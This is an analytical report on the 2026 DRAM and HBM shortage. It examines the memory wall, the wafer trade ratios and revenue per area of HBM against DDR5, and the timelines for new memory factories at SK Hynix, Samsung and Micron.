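The memory wall is a limit inside a machine, separate from any shortage in the market, and it would exist even if chips were free. An accelerator has room for only so many memory stacks, and each stack can deliver only so much data per second. The memory industry has had several gluts since Wulf and McKee named the wall, and AI processors were already waiting for data during the 2023 glut.

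The reverse also happens. A router maker can run short of NOR flash even though routers don't need fast memory.

In 2026 speakers and journalists often treated the memory wall and the memory shortage as one problem. A Tom's Hardware headline linked a memory wall that was "getting worse" to rising prices. In September, Micron executives warned that memory limited AI performance and that significant new supply might not arrive until 2028 (Liang, 2026, *Micron*). Patel and Singh also treat an International Energy Agency forecast that HBM will be scarce until at least the end of 2027 as a strong sign that memory is the technical constraint on AI as well as the economic one, but HBM could be scarce simply because AI companies are building data centres faster than memory makers can build factories.

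The memory wall raises demand for DRAM because designers put more HBM beside each processor and customers buy more accelerators to get enough total bandwidth. How far that demand exceeds supply still depends on how many accelerators companies buy and how many factories the memory makers build. The memory wall will very probably still exist in 2030, but that gives little support to SK Hynix's forecast that the shortage will last until then.

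Rani Borkar, who runs Microsoft's data-centre hardware division, said at the Semicon Taiwan trade fair that people see memory as a supply problem when "in reality, it is a system problem" (quoted in Peddie, 2026, *Memory efficiency becomes AI's constraint*). She is right that a company can get more work out of its existing memory by scheduling jobs better and leaving less of it idle, but a PC maker that can't get the modules it has ordered still has a supply problem.

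### Do models grow 240-fold every two years?

Nearly all language models are based on a design called the transformer. In a September note on an industry conference, Bank of America repeated the statistic that transformer models grow about 240-fold every two years while memory bandwidth and capacity only double, according to 赵 (2026), in *内存瓶颈难破？*.

The figure goes back to the first version of *AI and Memory Wall*, a blog post by Gholami and his colleagues from March 2021. Its data on language models ends in 2020, after a period of rapid growth. OpenAI's GPT-1 had 110 million parameters in June 2018, and its GPT-3 had 175 billion less than two years later. The estimate is sensitive to the choice of models and years. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Narayanan, Gale and colleagues put the growth at roughly tenfold a year, or 100-fold every two years. The 2024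 version of *AI and Memory Wall* gives 410-fold every two years for 2018 to 2022. In that version, the doubling refers only to the memory capacity of a single GPU, and bandwidth has a separate, lower growth rate.

The claimed growth rate of 240-fold every two years doesn't describe current models. If it had held since GPT-3, the largest model in 2026 would have about 2.4 quintillion parameters, and a single copy at two bytes per parameter would take up 4.8 exabytes (4.8 billion GB). TrendForce reported an estimate that the major AI services, private clouds and the training of new models need about 3 exabytes of memory in total.

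Omdia found that the parameter counts of leading models had grown by only about 5% a year since 2021, after rising more than 100-fold in the previous two years, according to Cyprus Mail. For a while they even shrank. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, had about 200 billion and 400 billion parameters, compared with a reported 1.8 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023. It also suggests that the shrinking was unlikely to last. Most leading developers keep their models' sizes secret, so all these figures are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for the 240-fold claim to be true.

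Memory demand has kept rising anyway, because of longer contexts, longer answers and more users. This growth is harder to forecast because it depends on how people use AI and what they will pay for it. Previously, forecasters could extrapolate from model sizes, even if inaccurately.

### What chipmakers presented in Santa Clara

The AI Infra Summit was held in Santa Clara, California, from 15 to 17 September 2026. The organisers expected more than 8,000 people, according to *삼성·SK하이닉스 美 'AI 인프라 서밋' 출격…LA선 젠슨 황·나델라 뜬다* (권, 2026). Micron was due to discuss the memory wall on a panel with Microsoft and AMD. Bank of America's analysts found wide agreement that data centres should divide memory and storage into tiers that can grow separately, and reserve fast, expensive memory for the data that needs it.

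Dave Lazovsky, an executive at the data-centre chip designer Marvell, said that KV caches could outgrow HBM, so systems would have to reload data from slower memory or calculate it again, which adds delay and uses more power. *当AI进入工作流* (李, 2026), which summarises a note by the bank Citi, also reports that Peter DeSantis of Amazon Web Services named memory bandwidth per unit of cost as the main advantage of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Neither statement implies that data centres will buy less DRAM.

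Samsung presented zHBM, which would place the HBM stack on top of the processor instead of beside it, so data would travel a shorter distance. In August, Samsung (2026) had projected about eight times the performance of HBM5, a generation not yet on sale. By the summit, its projection was four to eight times. Samsung has shown only a concept model and has not given a shipping date. Because zHBM is still DRAM, it would help with the memory wall but not with the shortage.

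Qualcomm's proposal, high-bandwidth compute (HBC), stacks LPDDR on the processor. Qualcomm said this delivers about six times as much bandwidth as HBM for the same power. LPDDR is also a kind of DRAM, but using it instead of HBM could free some factory capacity, because HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as DDR5 for the same number of bits.

SK Hynix promoted processing in memory (PIM), in which the memory chip does some of the calculations itself and sends less data to the processor. It had already shown a PIM card at the previous year's summit (SK hynix, 2025). PIM doesn't reduce the space that the weights and caches take up. SK Hynix also claimed 288 times the capacity per rack of SRAM, the small, very fast memory built into processors. SRAM holds so little that this comparison doesn't show how much DRAM a customer would save.

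The proposals most likely to reduce demand for DRAM replace some of it with flash. High-bandwidth flash (HBF), which SK Hynix is developing with Sandisk, stacks NAND flash to hold about ten times as much data as HBM and deliver it faster than an SSD. Samsung says its Z-NAND, a stack of SLC NAND, can be read as fast as LPDDR5 and stores about ten times as many bits as DRAM in the same area. Flash is slow to write and wears out when rewritten often, so both would be better for storing model weights and old parts of a conversation than a cache that changes with every token.

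| Proposal | Company | Effect on demand for DRAM | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| zHBM | Samsung | None, or an increase | No date |
| HBC | Qualcomm | Moves it from HBM to LPDDR | No date |
| PIM | SK Hynix | Little | Card on show since 2025 |
| Shared memory (CXL) | Samsung | Some reduction | First modules already on sale |
| SALT-KV cache software | SK Hynix | Some reduction | No date |
| Z-NAND | Samsung | Possible reduction | Samples from 2028 |
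| HBF | SK Hynix | Possible reduction | Commercial use planned for 2030 |

CXL is a connection that lets several processors share a pool of memory. Normally a server can't use idle memory in the server next to it, so operators have to give each machine enough memory for its busiest moment. With a shared pool, they could buy less memory in total. SK hynix's *HPE Discover 2026* (2026) describes a similar system for AI. SALT-KV moves caches between tiers according to how often the system needs them, as Dynamo does.

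HBF would arrive in the last year of SK Hynix's forecast. Z-NAND could come earlier, but customers usually test samples for many months before they order in volume, so it probably won't replace much DRAM before 2029. Both also need NAND factory capacity, which is in short supply too.

### Savings that developers can make now

Changes to the models can save memory much sooner because they don't need a new chip. The simplest is quantization, which stores each number less precisely. Patel and Singh report that some methods reduce weights from 16 bits to three or four with little loss of accuracy. At four bits, the 140 GB model shrinks to 35 GB. Storing the KV cache at one byte per value instead of two would halve its size.

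Developers have also redesigned the cache to use less memory. In the original transformer, every head had its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention makes several heads share one set, which is why the Llama example has only 8 key-value heads for its 64 attention heads. Without sharing, its cache for 131,072 tokens would be 344 GB instead of 43 GB. The Chinese developer DeepSeek compresses keys and values further with multi-head latent attention.

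Mixture-of-experts models, a newer design, use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the data that the processor reads, but it may need any of the parameters for the next token, so all of them have to stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, uses 12.9 billion parameters per token but has to store 46.7 billion.

Current demand for memory already reflects many of these savings. Grouped-query attention is standard in several of the main families of open models, so subtracting its eightfold saving from a forecast for 2028 would count it twice. Further improvements could still reduce orders, but only if AI companies don't use the memory they save for something else. A company that has all the users it wants could buy less HBM if its cache were halved, but one limited by memory would probably serve more people or allow longer conversations.

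In 2026 the second case looked more likely, since HBM customers wanted far more than SK Hynix could supply. The same thing had happened before in AI research, where Gholami and colleagues noticed that whenever GPUs gained more memory, researchers designed new models to fill it.

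## How manufacturers divide their wafers among products

A wafer of HBM dies yields only about a third as many bits as a wafer of DDR5, so when memory makers switch wafers to HBM for AI processors, they produce less memory in total and have less for PCs, phones and ordinary servers.

### The wafer trade ratio

The wafer trade ratio compares the number of wafers needed to make HBM with the number needed to make the same capacity of ordinary DRAM, such as DDR5. At a ratio of 3, HBM takes three times as many wafers.

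Much of the difference comes from die size. A DRAM die consists of banks, blocks of cells that can work at the same time. An HBM4 die has 256 banks and a DDR5 die has 32, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Running so many banks in parallel takes extra wiring for data and power, and HBM also needs room for its vertical connections, called through-silicon vias (TSVs). The extra wiring and the TSVs take up die area that stores no data.

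Stacking then wastes some of the dies. The maker thins them, selects those that pass its tests and bonds them together, but a fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of surviving, a stack of eight works 85% of the time, a stack of twelve 78% and a stack of sixteen 72%. If an HBM die takes up 2.25 times as much area per bit as DDR5, and a quarter of the dies are lost in stacking, HBM needs 2.25 ÷ 0.75 = 3 times as much wafer area per usable bit.

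Micron has given the clearest figures for current products. In June 2026 its operations chief, Manish Bhatia, said the ratio was more than three and rising with each generation, according to S&P Global (2026). At the Hot Chips conference in August, Micron's Raghu Sreeramaneni gave a ratio of roughly three for HBM3E compared with DDR5. He added that newer products were not narrowing the gap and that Micron could close it only by giving up performance. The ratio for HBM4 should therefore be somewhat above three. In November, TrendForce gave a range of three to four, according to *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short* (Sean, 2026).

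Moving wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM reduces total memory output if HBM needs more wafers per unit of memory. For example, if a maker gets one unit of ordinary DRAM from each of 100 wafers and moves 10 of them to HBM, the remaining 90 wafers yield 90 units. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per unit, the other 10 yield about 3.3 units, so ordinary DRAM output falls by 10% and total memory output by about 6.7%. If HBM needs four times as many, the total falls by 7.5%.

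### How much of the shortage HBM explains

In June, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimated how much of the three largest makers' DRAM output goes into HBM. The last column of the table shows the trade ratio calculated from the two shares.

| End of year | HBM share of DRAM wafers | HBM share of DRAM bits | Implied trade ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
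| 2025 | 18% | 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 22% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 30% | 13% | 2.9 |

These ratios are slightly lower than Micron's, probably because they include ordinary DRAM from older factories, whereas Micron compared HBM with DDR5 only. DRAM makers name their manufacturing processes 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest, and a 1c wafer yields about 70% more bits than a 1a wafer, according to SemiAnalysis. HBM is made with the newer processes, while some ordinary DRAM is still made with the older ones, which lowers the average number of bits per wafer for ordinary DRAM. Some sources give much higher shares for AI memory, such as the "up to 40 percent" in Borecraft's *Samsung’s P4 HBM pivot tightens the 2027 DRAM crunch* (2026), but that figure covers only Samsung's and SK Hynix's advanced capacity.

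When Chey Tae-won made his March forecast, he said the immediate problem was the number of wafers that HBM requires, Williams reported. TrendForce's figures partly support him. If HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, factories that put 22% of their wafers into HBM make about 15% fewer bits than if they made only ordinary DRAM. That reduction is larger than the 6.3% DRAM shortfall that Gartner forecast for 2026 (Pant (2026), in *Forecast*).

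However, most of that loss had already happened by the end of 2025. Raising HBM's share from 18% to 22% cuts total bits by 3% if nothing else changes, and ordinary DRAM by about 5%. Gartner expected DRAM prices to rise by 125% in 2026. A 3% loss of output seems too small to explain such an increase, so the extra orders for server memory were probably the larger cause. HBM production had already left the industry with little spare capacity when those orders arrived.

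The next increase in HBM's share of wafers, from 22% to 30%, is bigger. It would cut ordinary DRAM output by about 10% and total bits by 6%, again assuming the same factories and processes. Newer processes and new factories will offset some or all of this, but HBM will take part of the added output that PC and phone makers are waiting for.

### Revenue per square millimetre

A maker with full factories can't make more of everything, so it has to compare what each product earns from the same piece of silicon:

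*revenue per mm² = price per gigabit × gigabits per mm² × yield*

Yield is the share of the silicon that ends up in chips the maker can sell. At a price of $1 per gigabit, a density of 0.4 gigabits per square millimetre and a yield of 90%, the maker earns $0.36 per square millimetre. TrendForce calculated its June estimates the same way, using die sizes, yields and prices per gigabit. In a report sold by GII Research, TrendForce also wrote that suppliers base their prices on the value of a wafer when capacity is limited.

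At a trade ratio of 3, a wafer of HBM yields a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM, so HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to earn the same revenue per wafer. If ordinary DRAM sells for $0.50 per gigabit, HBM has to sell for $1.50, and if ordinary DRAM rises to $1.50, HBM has to reach $4.50.

Revenue is a fair guide to profit here. HBM costs about three times as much to make as ordinary DRAM, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026*. If that is the cost per bit, and an HBM wafer yields a third as many bits, a finished wafer of either costs about the same.

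### How ordinary DRAM overtook HBM

HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce. If an HBM wafer yielded a third as many bits as a DDR5 wafer, it brought in at least a third more revenue, which gave manufacturers good reason to move capacity to HBM.

That October, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3E during 2026. Cloud companies were ordering more server memory, while three makers were competing to sell HBM3E to buyers who had ample stocks. In December, TrendForce reported that some suppliers were already moving capacity to DDR5.

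TrendForce found that in the first quarter of 2026, a wafer of HBM began to bring in less revenue and profit than a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules. By late August, HBM's profitability was roughly 40 percentage points lower than DDR5's, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026).

HBM prices lagged behind ordinary DRAM prices because manufacturers sell HBM a year at a time. In December 2025, Micron told investors that it had already agreed the price and volume of all its HBM for 2026, so it could not raise those prices when DDR5 prices soared a few weeks later. In January, analysts expected SK Hynix's HBM prices to rise by only 1% over the year and its ordinary DRAM prices by 78%, according to S&P Global (2026).

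Some coverage did not reflect the change. In January, S&P Global still described HBM as the product with much higher margins. In July, *메모리 반도체 3사, 'HBM4 수율' 경쟁 점화…하반기 수익 판가름* (권, 2026) reported that the three makers were trying to raise their HBM4 yields because HBM had large margins and ordinary DRAM prices were rising more slowly. Better yields would help, since they lower the trade ratio, but DDR5 remained far ahead even as its price rises slowed.

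TechInsights found that HBM and DDR5 sold for almost the same price per bit in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware wrote in August that HBM sold for about five times as much per bit, which would mean that an HBM wafer still earned about two-thirds more than a DDR5 wafer. TechInsights' finding fits TrendForce's results much better, and the fivefold figure probably dates from 2025.

### What a square millimetre earned in 2026

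The table applies the formula to four cases. The HBM prices are TrendForce averages reported by Sean. The DDR5 price is the 21 September spot price from Silva's *New DRAM value‑per‑area chart draws attention amid rising memory prices*. The DDR4 price is the August contract price of $25 for an 8-gigabit chip. The densities for DDR5 (1b process) and DDR4 (1z) come from Sina's *AI需求推动DRAM价值飙升* (2026). The HBM density is a third of the DDR5 density, which allows for stacking losses. Ordinary yield losses would lower all four results.

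| Product | Price per gigabit | Gigabits per mm² | Revenue per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, 2026 average | $1.67 | 0.145 | $0.24 |
| HBM, 2027 forecast | $3.70 | 0.145 | $0.54 |
| DDR5, September 2026 | $1.55 | 0.436 | $0.68 |
| DDR4, August 2026 | $3.13 | 0.273 | $0.85 |

On these figures, DDR5 earned almost three times as much as HBM from the same wafer area. The real gap was probably different, because makers sell most DDR5 under contracts rather than at the spot price. But DDR5 would still lead even if the figures were considerably off. With HBM at $1.67 per gigabit and a ratio of 3, DDR5 earns more at any price above $0.56 per gigabit.

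DDR4 comes out highest, even though the big memory manufacturers have been abandoning it. That doesn't mean they made a mistake, because DDR4 is expensive only while it is scarce, and the price would fall if Samsung moved many wafers back to it. Most buyers make older or cheaper designs and will eventually switch to DDR5. A manufacturer that upgrades the production line instead can get many more bits from each wafer for years.

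Manufacturers choose between servers, phones and PCs mostly on price, since chips made with the same process have similar densities. In Gartner's March forecast, servers account for 38% of DRAM bits in 2026 but 45% of revenue, so a gigabyte sold for a server would bring in about a third more than one sold elsewhere. Gartner expected makers to move many wafers to memory for AI servers. It also expected high prices and scarcity to reduce demand from phones and PCs, measured in gigabytes, by 7%.

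Server and PC modules can often use the same DDR5 dies, so a manufacturer can redirect them after the wafers are finished. Phones need LPDDR dies, which the manufacturer has to plan months ahead. AI servers now use LPDDR too, so phone makers have to compete with data centres for it.

### What the makers did with their wafers

SK Hynix was losing DRAM market share because of its focus on HBM, and it responded as the formula suggests. In June it was slowing its move to HBM4 and putting more effort into ordinary DRAM, according to a Korean report cited in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Split on HBM4 Strategy* (2026). It scaled back a plan to upgrade some HBM3E lines to HBM4. TrendForce cut its estimate of the company's 2026 HBM4 shipments from 4.5 billion gigabits to 4 billion.

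Profit may not have been the only reason. In April TrendForce had reported that SK Hynix would cut HBM4 shipments by 20–30% because of delays to Nvidia's Rubin accelerator. That cut would leave SK Hynix with spare wafers regardless of DDR5 prices.

In July, *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels* (Wang, 2026) reported that both companies were using their flexible capacity for server DDR5 and other ordinary memory while still making the HBM they had promised. This is probably the best description of how makers behaved in 2026. Contracts fixed most of their HBM output, and they allocated the remaining capacity according to prices.

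Samsung was also looking for ways to make more HBM. On 16 September, Farooqui (2026) reported in *Samsung may outsource DDR5 production to make more expensive HBM* that Samsung might have another company make some of its DDR5. This plan makes more sense as preparation for 2027, when HBM contracts would have new prices, than as a way to maximize revenue per wafer in 2026.

### Why HBM's share is still set to grow

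Buyers who wanted more HBM in 2027 had to pay manufacturers enough to make up for the DDR5 they would forgo producing. In August analysts expected HBM contract prices to rise by more than 50%, and UBS expected a 79% rise. By November TrendForce forecast a 122% rise, from an average of $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70, with HBM4 at $3 to $5.50.

Even that may not be enough for HBM to earn more per wafer than ordinary DRAM again. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce also expected ordinary DRAM prices to keep rising, by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 3–8% in the second. If the September DDR5 price rises at the bottom of each range, it will reach about $1.84 per gigabit by mid-2027. HBM would then have to sell for about $5.50 per gigabit to earn as much per wafer, which is the top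 of TrendForce's range for HBM4. HBM could still earn more if large customers pay much less for DDR5 than the spot price.

TrendForce nevertheless expects HBM to take 30% of wafers by the end of 2027. Today's prices overstate the revenue per wafer that makers would earn from a large shift back to DDR5, because the added supply would push its price down. A maker that moved a few thousand wafers to DDR5 might earn the full $0.68 per square millimetre, but if all three makers moved a tenth of their capacity, they would earn less on every DDR5 chip they sold.

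An accelerator can't ship without HBM, and until it ships, nobody needs the DDR5 and LPDDR for the rest of its server. A maker that let HBM run short could therefore reduce demand for its other products. It might also lose its place as a supplier to Nvidia or Google, which take months to approve a new HBM supplier. TechInsights expects HBM to become more expensive relative to other DRAM through the rest of the decade, and a company that shares this view would accept lower earnings for a year or two to keep its HBM customers.

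Equipment limits how fast makers can shift wafers to HBM. Samsung had enough TSV capacity for 180,000 wafers a month and SK Hynix for 200,000, according to TrendForce figures in Sean's report. TrendForce expects Samsung to reach 280,000 and SK Hynix 260,000 by the end of 2027, a combined increase of 42%. Moving back to DDR5 is easier because DDR5 needs no stacking, but makers still have to use different die designs.

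Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron's management named a higher trade ratio as one cause of rising DRAM costs per bit when it released results for the quarter to the end of May.

### DRAM compared with leading-edge processors

In September 2026 an analyst who posts as Kurnal calculated that some DRAM was worth more per square millimetre than the most advanced processor silicon. The result spread after Shilov (2026) reported it on 22 September in *Memory chips are now more expensive than compute chips*.

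For processors, Kurnal used the prices that TSMC reportedly charges per wafer. TSMC is a Taiwanese foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others, and it makes most advanced processors. A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 square millimetres. A wafer made with TSMC's newest process, N2, costs about $30,000, or $0.424 per square millimetre. One made with the older N3 process costs about $20,000, or $0.283 per square millimetre. Overclock3D's *TSMC 2nm yields push past 90% as wafer costs reach $30,000* gives a lower N3 price of $18,000, or $0.255 per square millimetre.

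For DRAM, Kurnal assumed a price of $1.50 per gigabit and multiplied it by the density of each process:

| Silicon | Typical products | Value per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, 1y process | Older DRAM | $0.329 |
| DRAM, 1z process | DDR4, LPDDR5 | $0.410 |
| DRAM, 1b process | DDR5, HBM3E | $0.654 |
| TSMC N3 | Advanced processors | $0.283 |
| TSMC N2 | Newest processors | $0.424 |

The 1b DRAM is worth 54% more than N2 silicon. MPAK (2026), in *Память DRAM настолько породажала*, added that even the older 1z DRAM was worth about as much as N2, which would be impossible in a normal market. The assumed price was realistic, since a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip averaged $24.80 on the spot market on 21 September, or $1.55 per gigabit. That price raises the value of 1b DRAM to $0.676.

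The calculation leaves out yield. At $0.654 per square millimetre, a whole wafer of 1b DRAM would be worth about $46,000, but the maker can't sell the faulty dies or the incomplete ones at the edge. If 85% of the area is usable, the wafer brings in about $39,000. A DRAM wafer brings in more than an N2 wafer as long as at least 65% of its area ends up in chips that sell. TSMC's price doesn't need this correction if customers pay for the whole wafer, including the faulty dies.

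Kurnal's result also doesn't apply to HBM, although makers use the 1b process for it. The calculation uses one price for all DRAM and assumes an HBM die is as dense as DDR5. With a third of that density and the average 2026 HBM price, HBM was worth $0.24 per square millimetre, less than N3. At TrendForce's forecast price for 2027, it would be worth $0.54, more than N2. The September finding therefore applies only to ordinary DRAM at spot prices, which was worth more per square millimetre than the HBM used beside AI processors.

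Silva cites an objection from Tom's Hardware that the two figures aren't comparable, because the DRAM figure is what a finished product could sell for, while the TSMC figure is what a chip designer pays for manufacturing. The designer still has to pay for packaging and absorb the yield losses. This difference matters when comparing the value of the chips, but it's reasonable to use the figures to compare what each factory earns from its silicon, since the wafer price is TSMC's revenue.

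Memory makers' advantage over logic chipmakers may be even larger in profit than in revenue. Memory usually needs fewer mask layers, or rounds of patterning, than logic, so its makers get more output from the money they spend on factories, according to I-Connect007's *AI-Fueled Supercycle Propels Memory Market Revenue*. TrendForce reported that Samsung's memory division and SK Hynix were expected to earn gross margins of 63–67% in the last quarter of 2025, compared with the 60% that TSMC forecast for itself.

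The comparison reverses for finished processors. Suppose an AI accelerator has 1,600 square millimetres of logic and 192 GB of HBM, and sells for $30,000. At N2 prices, the logic costs about $680 before yield losses. The HBM, at $1.67 per gigabit, costs about $2,600. Subtracting the HBM leaves about $27,400, or $17 per square millimetre of logic, which is 26 times the value of the same area of 1b DRAM. That amount also covers design, software and packaging, but much of it is profit for the designer. According to SemiWiki, the cost of silicon is likewise a small part of the price of an Nvidia accelerator.

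This also helps explain why AI companies could outbid everyone else for memory. If the price of HBM rose to $3.70 per gigabit, the memory in this accelerator would cost about $3,100 more, roughly a tenth of its selling price. A phone maker has far less profit to cover a similar rise in the price of DRAM.

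## How long it takes to add memory production

AI companies can outbid phone makers for chips from existing factories, but adding production takes years. Chey Tae-won estimated in June 2026 that a new memory factory takes at least three years. On 7 August 2026 SK Hynix's board approved two new factories. The first, a NAND factory called M17 in the South Korean city of Cheongju, should start operating in the first half of 2029.

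### From the decision to full output

A factory needs a large site, a very steady electricity supply and a lot of water to rinse wafers between steps. Securing these can take longer than construction. SK Hynix chose a site in Yongin, south of Seoul, in 2019, but groundwork for the first factory began only in February 2025. The Investor reported that the first phase of the site's power and water works was 99% complete by August 2026. M17 avoids most of this wait because SK Hynix already has three NAND factories in Cheongju and can use their land, power and water. Its construction is due to start six months after the board's approval.

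Building the shell and fitting out a cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, takes about two years. SK Hynix expects to open the first cleanroom at Yongin in February 2027, 24 months after the start of groundwork reported in The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix to Begin Construction of Phase 2 of Yongin Fab 1*. The company has allowed 22 months for M17 and 23 for the second Yongin factory.

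Installing the tools takes another nine to 24 months, depending on how one counts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron to begin work on $100 billion New York megafab imminently*. Production can start before all the tools are in place, but each wafer takes several months to make. Large customers then test samples from the new line before ordering in volume.

Early wafers also contain many faulty dies. If engineers raise the yield from 60% to 90%, the same number of wafers produces 50% more working chips. Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) reported that its newest DRAM process had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous one, so this stage can be shortened.

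SK Hynix's M15X factory, also in Cheongju, is a recent example of the later stages. By late October 2025, after two years of construction, the company had opened it and begun moving in tools (The Asia Business Daily, *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"*, 2025). It planned to make HBM there from 2026 and expects to reach maximum capacity at the end of that year (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). That would be a little over three years from the start of construction to full output.

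### Capital spending

SK Hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from roughly 30 trillion in 2025, Ganglani reported. The 2026 figure is less than half of the company's third-quarter operating profit, and the company also plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, so a lack of cash is not delaying its factories. In October, managers said capital spending would rise considerably in 2027 to pay for advanced tools, the first Yongin factory and other infrastructure, according to 董.

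Much of the industry's new spending goes on buildings, which produce nothing until the tools arrive. Until 2024 Micron spent most of its capital budget on equipment. Buildings took about a third of the budget in the 2026 financial year and will take nearly half in 2027, according to *美光：2027年近半资本开支盖厂房，位元供给增速仍只有20%出头* (李, 2026). Analysts expect the 2027 budget to be about $55 billion. Micron has forecast about $25 billion for the first half and more for the second, and said it was spending early because new sites need so much preparation, according to *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点* (鲍, 2026). A record budget in 2027 will therefore add much less memory that year than it would if all the money went on tools.

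A memory maker with a finished building shell can probably add output in one or two years instead of three or more. SK Hynix told analysts that it would build the shells at Yongin and M17 earlier than planned, but open the cleanrooms in stages and install tools according to demand. Micron described a similar approach.

SK Hynix's forecast cites long construction times. These are a good reason to expect tight supply until about 2028, because nobody can now finish a new factory much sooner. They are a weaker reason to expect tight supply in 2029 and 2030, when output will depend more on how many tools memory makers decide to install.

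### Denser processes and converted lines

A maker can also get more bits from its existing factories by moving to a denser process. SK Hynix is quickly increasing the share of its DRAM made with the 1c process, which yields about 70% more bits per wafer than 1a. In NAND, makers add bits mainly by stacking more layers of cells. SK Hynix planned to make more than half of its Korean NAND output with its 321-layer process in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元* (杨, 2026).

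The gain takes time because the maker has to stop a line to change its tools. Suppose a company makes all its DRAM with the 1a process and moves 20 of every 100 wafers to 1c. Once the new lines run well, total output is 14% higher. If those lines stand idle for three months during the change, output in the first year rises by only about 5.5%, and poor early yields would reduce the gain further.

Moving to a denser process has also become harder. Each move usually adds manufacturing steps, so producing the same number of wafers takes more tools and cleanroom space. Micron's managers told a UBS conference, in remarks reported on 3 December, that such upgrades now add fewer bits than they used to. Newer products offset part of the gain, because HBM's trade ratio is rising and the next generation of LPDDR has larger dies.

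Converting a production line from one type of memory to another is faster than building a factory, but it mostly changes which memory is scarce. Switching a line from NAND to DRAM, for example, reduces NAND output. Moving wafers from HBM back to DDR5 would raise total output, but SK Hynix's HBM commitments for 2027 limit how many it can move.

### The main projects

The table gives the latest dates for the largest projects. Some dates are for the opening of a cleanroom and others are for the first wafers, which come months later.

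| Maker and site | Product | Date |
|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, M15X, Cheongju | DRAM for HBM | In production; full capacity at end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first factory | DRAM | First of six cleanrooms in February 2027 |
| SK Hynix, P&T7, Cheongju | Testing and HBM packaging | Lines complete in October 2027 and February 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Cleanroom in second half of 2028; volume output in third quarter of 2029 |
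| SK Hynix, M17, Cheongju | NAND | First cleanroom in December 2028; operation in first half of 2029 |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, second factory | DRAM, including HBM | First cleanroom in June 2029 |
| Samsung, P5, Pyeongtaek | DRAM | 2028, under a plan from November 2025 |
| Samsung, P5 Fab 2, Pyeongtaek | DRAM | No date |
| Micron, first new Idaho factory | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Mid-2027 |
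| Micron, Hiroshima, Japan | DRAM | Mid-2028 |
| Micron, second new Idaho factory | DRAM | Mid-2028 or late 2028 |
| Micron, Singapore | NAND | 2028 |
| Micron, New York, first factory | DRAM | 2030 |

TrendForce's *SK hynix Unveils KRW 100T Cheongju Investment* (2026) gives the start date for M17. Micron's July press release gave a date of late 2028 for the second Idaho factory, according to Construction Dive, while 李's December report gives mid-2028. Micron may have moved the factory's schedule forward, or the mid-2028 date may refer to a different milestone.

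Buying a ready-made building saves time. Micron agreed in January 2026 to buy the Tongluo site, including its cleanroom, from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC, but it still needs until mid-2027 to start production there.

Samsung's dates are the least certain. In August the company was about six months ahead of schedule on P5 and was preparing to build P5 Fab 2 alongside it, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Memory Giants Race Ahead* (2026). Together they should have about as much capacity as Samsung's four existing factories in Pyeongtaek. Borecraft's *Samsung expands DRAM production capacity*, citing the Seoul Economic Daily, puts their cost at more than 160 trillion won.

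#### Yongin

SK Hynix's new complex in Yongin will have four factories. The company now wants to finish them all by 2033, twelve years earlier than it first planned. It announced in February 2026 that the first factory will cost about 31 trillion won, not including equipment. That factory will have six cleanrooms in two buildings.

The first cleanroom opens in February 2027, a date some reports mistake for the start of production. If that cleanroom fills up as quickly as M15X did, it will reach full output around April 2028. SK Hynix has spread its spending on the other five cleanrooms and the rest of the first factory through December 2030. Much of the factory's capacity could therefore arrive near the end of the forecast shortage.

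#### Doubling capacity in five years

In June, Chey promised to double SK Hynix's wafer capacity. That would bring it to about 1 million wafers a month by 2030 or 2031, according to TweakTown's *SK Hynix plans to double wafer production capacity by 2030*, implying that capacity is about 500,000 now. Memory makers seldom publish such figures for individual factories.

Doubling wafer capacity in five years means growth of about 15% a year. That alone would be too slow to meet DRAM demand, which SK Hynix expects to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027. To produce 25% more bits each year, the company would also need process upgrades that yield about 9% more bits per wafer, or more than that if HBM took a growing share of wafers. Capacity is also unlikely to grow evenly, because the second Yongin factory will not open until mid-2029.

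### Why the Indiana plant adds no wafers

The Indiana plant will only stack and connect dies from wafers that SK Hynix makes in South Korea. The first cleanroom is due to open in October 2028, according to 财联社's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

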